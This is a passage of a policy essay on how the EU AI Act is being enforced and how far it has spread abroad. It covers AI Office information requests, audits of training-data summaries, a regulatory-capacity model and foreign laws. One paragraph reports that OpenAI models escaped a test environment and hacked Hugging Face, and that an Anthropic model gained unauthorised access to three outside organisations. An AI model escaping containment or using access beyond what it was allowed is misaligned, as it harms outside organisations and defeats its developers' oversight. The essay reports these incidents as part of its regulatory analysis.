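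The Commission first used its enforcement powers under the AI Act on 24 August 2026, three weeks after they took effect. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes formal letters headed "Simple request for information" in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the Commission asked some of the leading developers how they prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. It also asked more than thirty companies about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

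Two incidents that summer posed a harder test. OpenAI models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story. In November it asked for more details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

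Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). If the Act applies to a model only once it is on the market, the Commission has no power over a large part of what makes advanced models dangerous. All the enforcement steps known by early December 2026 were requests for information, not fines or restrictions, but four months is a short time for a case of this kind.

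The duty to publish training-data summaries offers a better measure of compliance because outsiders can check it. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports an audit from 7 August. The researchers, based in Ireland, searched for summaries by hand, found 39 and graded 38 against the Act and the Commission's explanatory note. Most got a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The template asks which internet domains a provider crawled, but no provider named the specific websites. The researchers also judged that 20 models should have had a summary but did not. That count excludes older models for which enforcement starts only in 2027.

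A compliance rate of 39 out of 59, or about two thirds, would be misleading because one document can cover a whole family of models, so the two numbers count different things. The 20 is also a preliminary judgment. OpenAI, for example, published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which might be lawful if Sol is a modified version of Luna. Some summaries were also so hard to find that the audit may have missed others.

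Which companies published summaries is more informative than how many did. Most of the large American developers had published something, however vague, but among Chinese providers the researchers found a summary only from MiniMax. Several of the others, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, release models that anyone can download. The lack of summaries from them is what we would expect if companies comply when exclusion from the EU market would hurt them, though Chinese developers may just have paid less attention to the rule.

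### Two different results

Bach and Newman multiply the components of capacity, so strengthening the weakest one raises capacity most. For general-purpose models, the weakest is expertise. If expertise had a hypothetical score of 0.4, coherence 0.9 and sanctioning authority 0.8, capacity would be 0.288. Raising expertise by 0.2 would increase capacity by half, while raising sanctioning authority by the same amount would increase it by a quarter. On this reasoning, the EU would gain more from hiring evaluators than from threatening larger fines.

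For high-risk systems, the weakest component is sanctioning authority. It is effectively zero until December 2027 because no duties are in force before then, so the product of the components is also zero. After that date, coherence will probably be the weakest, since 27 sets of authorities will share the work and many were late to start. Expertise is only slightly stronger while the standards remain unfinished. A single score for "the EU's capacity in AI" would not show which component is weakest or when that changes.

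### Would the EU use its powers?

Enforcement also depends on whether the EU is willing to use its powers and staff. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that the EU has repeatedly delayed the Act and that enforcement against the developers of the most advanced models is politically fragile. Technology rules with effects abroad once worked because they attracted little political attention, but in Leicht's view that time has passed. The US government now treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative.

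The United States is the obvious source of pressure, since most of the companies facing the largest fines are American. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) suggests that the new powers could worsen already tense relations between these companies and the Commission. According to Uuk's summary, the *Financial Times* reported in November that Brussels had failed to persuade President Trump to support a global agreement on AI and hoped that his party's election losses would make one more likely. This is evidence of American resistance to common rules, but it does not show that pressure has stopped the Commission from penalising anyone, which would be hard to establish from outside.

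The postponements support Leicht's argument less than they seem to. They delay the rules on high-risk systems, which also burden European employers, banks and manufacturers. The Omnibus did not move the date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models, where American developers have the most to lose, and it gave the AI Office more power over the systems those developers build. If American pressure had been the main cause of the postponements, we would expect roughly the opposite.

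The European Union justifies the changes on practical grounds. In the regulation's preamble, it says that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that the changes should not reduce protection. The European Commission was also preparing guidance, including on the classification of high-risk systems and the reporting of serious incidents. It is reasonable not to punish companies for failing to meet requirements that nobody has specified. But the promise about protection is hard to reconcile with the exemption for systems already on sale. Member states were responsible for setting up the national authorities, so that delay is itself a sign of weak capacity.

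Bach and Newman's theory can account for political will through p, the perceived chance of a penalty. We can write p as a × w, where a is the chance that the regulator finds a breach and is able to punish it, and w is the chance that it then chooses to. If a is 0.6 and w is 0.2, p is only 0.12. A capable regulator that nobody expects to act therefore has no more influence than an incapable one.

This saves the formula but makes the theory harder to test, because if the EU's rules fail to spread, a defender can always say afterwards that w must have been low. To avoid this, we would have to estimate w beforehand from something observable. The securities case suggests using the regulator's independence. The SEC was an independent agency, and Europe's gains came after it required its member states to create independent regulators too. The AI Office, by contrast, is part of the Commission, which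 also conducts the EU's trade negotiations with the United States and has other interests to protect. Independence should probably be added to Bach and Newman's three components.

The AI Office's exclusive authority makes this more important. Under the GDPR, Italy's regulator could act against ChatGPT on its own. If the Commission hesitates over a general-purpose model, no national authority can step in. Centralisation therefore makes enforcement more coherent but also concentrates political pressure on one institution. The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic show some willingness to act, but asking questions carries little political risk. Much more will depend on what the Commission does if the answers reveal a breach.

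## How far companies and governments abroad have followed the AI Act

Two years before the EU adopted the AI Act, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, expected parts of the law to spread abroad, partly because of the EU's regulatory capacity. They thought large US technology companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to apply the rules outside Europe. They also thought the Act could matter as the first detailed attempt to say what trustworthy AI requires in practice.

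Alex Engler expected a smaller effect in *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, a provision-by-provision analysis of the draft law that Brookings published the same year. He thought makers of regulated products such as medical devices would probably follow the EU's rules everywhere, because varying a production line is expensive. Foreign companies and governments, however, would help shape the technical standards behind those rules. In his view, LinkedIn would find it hard to separate out a European part of its algorithms, because they use data from one worldwide network. But a developer that builds a different hiring model for each client could apply the Act only to the models for European clients. Engler expected notices that a chatbot is not human to spread across websites because they cost almost nothing, but he considered this a minor change.

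Engler also cited a warning from the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, that Europe could lose its lead as other countries invested in their own capacity to regulate digital technology. Newman and Posner's view that capacity is relative implies the same.

Both forecasts came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which prompted legislators to add the rules on general-purpose models. The forecasts mainly concern the high-risk rules, which do not apply until December 2027, so it is too early to check most of their predictions.

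### What companies disclose

The broadest evidence on companies comes from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity that collected data on how 2,973 companies worldwide govern their use of AI. Hajdari reports in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* that 47 percent of the companies that cite the AI Act are headquartered outside the EU. The Foundation treats this as evidence of a Brussels effect, though not yet a broad one.

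The 47 percent is a share of a small group. Only 13 percent of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 percent of those cited the Act:

2,973 × 0.13 × 0.53 × 0.47 ≈ 96

So about 96 companies based outside the EU cited the Act, or 3 percent of the sample. About 34 of them were American.

The percentage also depends on which companies the Foundation sampled. If a quarter of the 2,973 were based in the EU, for example, about 15 percent of EU companies would have cited the Act, compared with 4 percent of the others. The Act would then seem much more of a European concern than "nearly half" suggests.

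The Act also binds foreign providers that serve the EU market, so many companies based abroad probably have a legal obligation to follow it, although Hajdari's article begins by saying they have none. Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, separates this legal reach from voluntary adoption by companies, because people call both "the Brussels effect". If an American company cites the Act because it sells hiring software in Germany, that is evidence only of legal reach. It would be an example of Bradford's de facto effect only if it also applied the Act's rules to the software it sells in Texas. We cannot tell from a citation in a company report which of these is happening.

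Citing the AI Act does not show that a company has changed what it does. Companies outside the EU that cite the Act do better than EU companies on AI plans, board oversight and openness about data. But only 12.4 percent of all the companies require a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those have not worked out how to do it. Even among the companies most engaged with the Act, fewer than one in four check whether their AI could harm employees' rights. The Brussels Times opinion piece *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* (2026) proposes the harder test of whether people can find out when a company is using AI and challenge harmful results.

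Information technology companies make up nearly 40 percent of the companies outside the EU that cite the AI Act in their disclosures, and the Foundation finds that citations are concentrated where companies have the most to gain from aligning with the EU. This pattern fits the regulatory capacity and market size arguments equally well. The companies made these disclosures before August 2026, while the Commission still could not fine model providers, so such fines could have influenced them only as a future prospect.

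### Can a company comply only in Europe?

Whether companies extend the Act's rules to the rest of the world depends largely on divisibility, meaning how easily they can follow those rules in Europe alone. Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that AI compliance is easier to divide than data protection was. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store data to comply with the GDPR, and then had no economic reason to keep weaker systems for other countries. An AI developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork, giving European customers full risk assessments and disclosures and other customers the minimum their own law requires. Running two levels of disclosure is cheap because the expensive part, building the model, is already done.

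Christoph makes an exception for the most advanced general-purpose models, where EU rules might eventually require changes to the model itself. He thinks these rules could influence developers worldwide only if the EU specifies them early enough.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is the main attempt to specify what the Act requires of providers of general-purpose models, who can use it to show that they comply. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still obey the Act, as Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) explains. According to Christoph's *The EU’s Real AI Leverage* (2026), the Code requires providers of the most advanced models to adopt a safety and security framework, evaluate models before release, write a report on each model and report serious incidents.

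Iradukunda, writing in October 2025 for the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research programme, argued that all the Code's safety measures apply to the model, not to the products built on it. According to Schwab and colleagues' summary, Iradukunda concludes that customising models for each market would cost too much, so the Code becomes the global baseline for the companies that sign it.

Each argument holds for some of the Code's duties. A company applies a rule worldwide if a separate European version would cost more than the extra profit from laxer rules elsewhere. A separate version costs almost nothing when the duty is to send a report to the AI Office, because the company can just not send the report to anyone else. For protection against theft, the cost is prohibitive, because guarding a model in Europe achieves little if thieves can take an identical copy from a server in another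 country.

Safety testing falls between these extremes. Once a developer has tested a model for dangerous capabilities, the results are valid in every country. But the developer could release the model elsewhere first and test it only before selling it in Europe. Some safeguards are filters that run alongside the model, and a company could in principle switch these off country by country. Iradukunda's argument is therefore strongest for security and for any safety measure built in during training.

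Even if signatories behave the same way everywhere, the Code may not be the reason. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. A company that does both worldwide may be complying with that law. Companies also helped write the Code, and Crum expects them to have drawn on practices from other markets. To isolate the EU's influence, we would need to find a practice that a company adopted everywhere after signing, that it had not already planned, and that no other law required.

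There is little evidence of that kind so far. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that the Code would probably shift leading developers towards safer practices. Hajdari reports that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and xAI have aligned with parts of it in the hope of keeping access to the European market. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, thought the Code's success would depend on the EU's political will and institutional capacity to enforce it, which is close to Bach and Newman's view.

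Products built on the models are easier to divide by market. Crum notes that developers already tailor AI to particular devices and customers, and that one model can often replace another without much disruption. Social networks are harder to divide because their value comes from connecting everyone. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* observes that large organisations can afford separate compliance teams for different jurisdictions, while mid-sized ones must stay out of some markets or accept legal risk. The companies with the most influence over AI can therefore keep their European paperwork separate most easily.

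EU paperwork can still spread abroad if reusing it takes less work than writing something new. Christoph proposes that the AI Office require a standard summary of each safety evaluation, covering the version tested, the evaluators' access, the methods and the hazards. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then decide whether to accept the evaluation without ordering another test. If every provider uses its own format, each country will design its own template, and companies will have to prepare several sets of documents.

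This route to influence needs regulatory expertise much more than penalties, as when the EU helped Southeast Asian countries with cosmetics regulation. It also makes late guidance costly. Schwab and colleagues report Christoph's warning that companies without clear guidance will build temporary compliance systems around their own reading of the law, and that these systems will be expensive to unify later.

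### What other governments have enacted

Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. The twenty exclude the United States and China but include the EU itself, France and Germany. In June and July 2026, five researchers examined laws, guidance, strategies and bills, and recorded every provision on assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, prohibiting uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. AI models helped to find and classify most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. Where a full search found nothing, the researchers recorded an absence, to distinguish missing rules from incomplete research.

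Of the roughly 380 provisions found, 85 (22 percent) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, together more than half. Britain had 12, all in laws on online safety and crime, and none placed a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. Ten jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own, but the AI Act applies directly in two of them, France and Germany.

Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. But they also say that South Korea has binding rules that range from a definition of the models covered to "assessment and evaluation duties", so their conclusion holds only if evaluating a model is defined narrowly. Even if South Korea is counted, only one of the 17 jurisdictions outside the EU has come close to the AI Act's central requirement for developers.

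The 22 percent figure may understate how much pressure companies face. None of Japan's 25 provisions is in binding law, but a Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". In the United Arab Emirates, a bank that ignores the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. The mapping also covers only general-purpose AI, so it would miss a country that copied just the EU's high-risk rules.

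Researchers counted 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI, 31 of them created for the purpose. Their count offers a way to check the warning that other countries' growing capacity would erode the EU's lead. Only four of the 31 have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill. Eleven jurisdictions have set up institutes that can evaluate AI, but only the AI Office can act on the findings. The other governments have built expertise without the authority to impose sanctions, which leaves their regulatory capacity close to zero in Bach and Newman's model. The EU's lead over them is intact, though the United States and China are the more important rivals.

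There has been less imitation of the Act than the capacity argument might seem to predict if the EU leads by so much. One possible reason is the lag that Bach and Newman expect, since the Commission's powers over model providers began only in August 2026. A better explanation is probably that the Act has no equivalent of the EU's adequacy test for other countries' privacy laws.

Under the AI Act, a company's access to the EU market depends on its own compliance, not on its home country's laws. Brazil or Japan therefore loses nothing directly if it does not copy the Act, however capable the AI Office becomes.

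Switzerland rejected a general AI law in favour of targeted changes to existing ones, according to Anda Bologa of CEPA, an American think tank. An expert who reviewed the mapping said Switzerland had few rules because it relied on the AI Act's reach beyond the EU. That reach seems to have made a Swiss law less necessary, rather than leading exporters to lobby for a similar law at home, as Bradford's account would suggest.

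### South Korea and Brazil

South Korea has gone furthest in enacting a general AI law of its own, while Brazil is considering a bill closer to the EU's.

| | South Korea's AI Basic Act | Brazil's AI bill |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Passed in December 2024, in force since January 2026 | Senate approved it in late 2024; still in committee at the end of July 2026 |
| Shared with the AI Act | Extra duties for "high-impact" systems, transparency rules, a computing threshold for advanced models | Tiers of excessive, high and lower risk; duties on providers to evaluate systems, assess large-scale risks and report incidents |
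| Missing or weaker | No outright bans like the EU's, no compulsory outside audit, very small fines | No legal force yet; industry opposition has weakened some high-risk rules |

South Korea's AI law adopts much of the EU's vocabulary but little of its sanctioning authority. The largest difference between the Korean law and the AI Act is in the penalties. Bologa puts the maximum Korean fine at 30 million won, about 21,000 euros. The EU can fine a model provider 15 million euros, about 700 times as much, or more if the provider's turnover is large. South Korea also combined its rules with tax breaks and research funds for its own AI companies.

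The two laws also cover different models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the provider can contest this. South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and the model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the EU's presumption but outside the Korean category. South Korea plainly did not copy the EU's figure. California's 2025 law also uses 10²⁶, but this does not prove that South Korea copied an American figure.

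Brazil has the second-largest number of binding provisions in the mapping, all of them in three criminal, judicial and electoral measures rather than in the bill that resembles the AI Act. Counting these provisions as European influence would be a mistake without evidence that their drafters drew on EU law. Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have also drafted bills with demanding duties for providers, but none had passed by the end of July 2026.

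Bologa collects several explanations for why the Act has few imitators. The Act is complicated, the EU adopted it before international bodies had settled on an approach, and companies must bear much of the cost before they can sell anything. Many governments also expect more benefit than harm from AI. None of these explanations concerns the EU's ability to enforce the law.

### Learning or pressure?

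Crum draws on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of "experimentalist governance" to offer an alternative to the Brussels effect. In this account, governments face a common problem and are unsure what will work, so each tries its own approach, watches the others' results and copies selectively. No single government sets the rules, and the EU and other countries learn from each other.

Crum doubts that other countries will copy the AI Act, because it leaves so many options open. Many of its standards are still to be written, and the European bodies that write them work closely with international standards bodies. The Act also sets up separate systems for supervising high-risk uses and general-purpose models. Crum based this argument on the nature of AI and the text of the Act in August 2025, before there was much evidence of the Act's effects.

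South Korea's selective borrowing fits Crum's theory well. But the theory allows governments either to converge on what works or to remain different, so almost any pattern of foreign laws is compatible with it. Differences between laws are also weak evidence of learning, because they would arise even if governments ignored one another. To support the theory, researchers would need evidence that regulators studied results elsewhere and changed their rules in response.

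Timing could help distinguish learning from the influence of regulatory capacity. If capacity matters, companies should extend their compliance and governments should copy more of the Act some time after the Commission first fines a developer or restricts a model. If governments are learning, they should copy rules that have demonstrably reduced harm, whether or not anyone has been fined. A successful penalty could encourage both responses, so it would also matter which countries react. Pressure should work best on countries whose companies sell a lot of AI in Europe. Learning should depend more on whether countries face similar problems and their regulators are in regular contact, as Bach and Newman found for the enforcement of insider trading rules.

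If the EU replaced part of the AI Act with a rule that had worked better in South Korea or California, Crum's theory would easily explain the change, but the capacity argument would not predict it. The 2026 amendments are poor evidence of such learning because the EU justified them mainly by pointing to its own delays.
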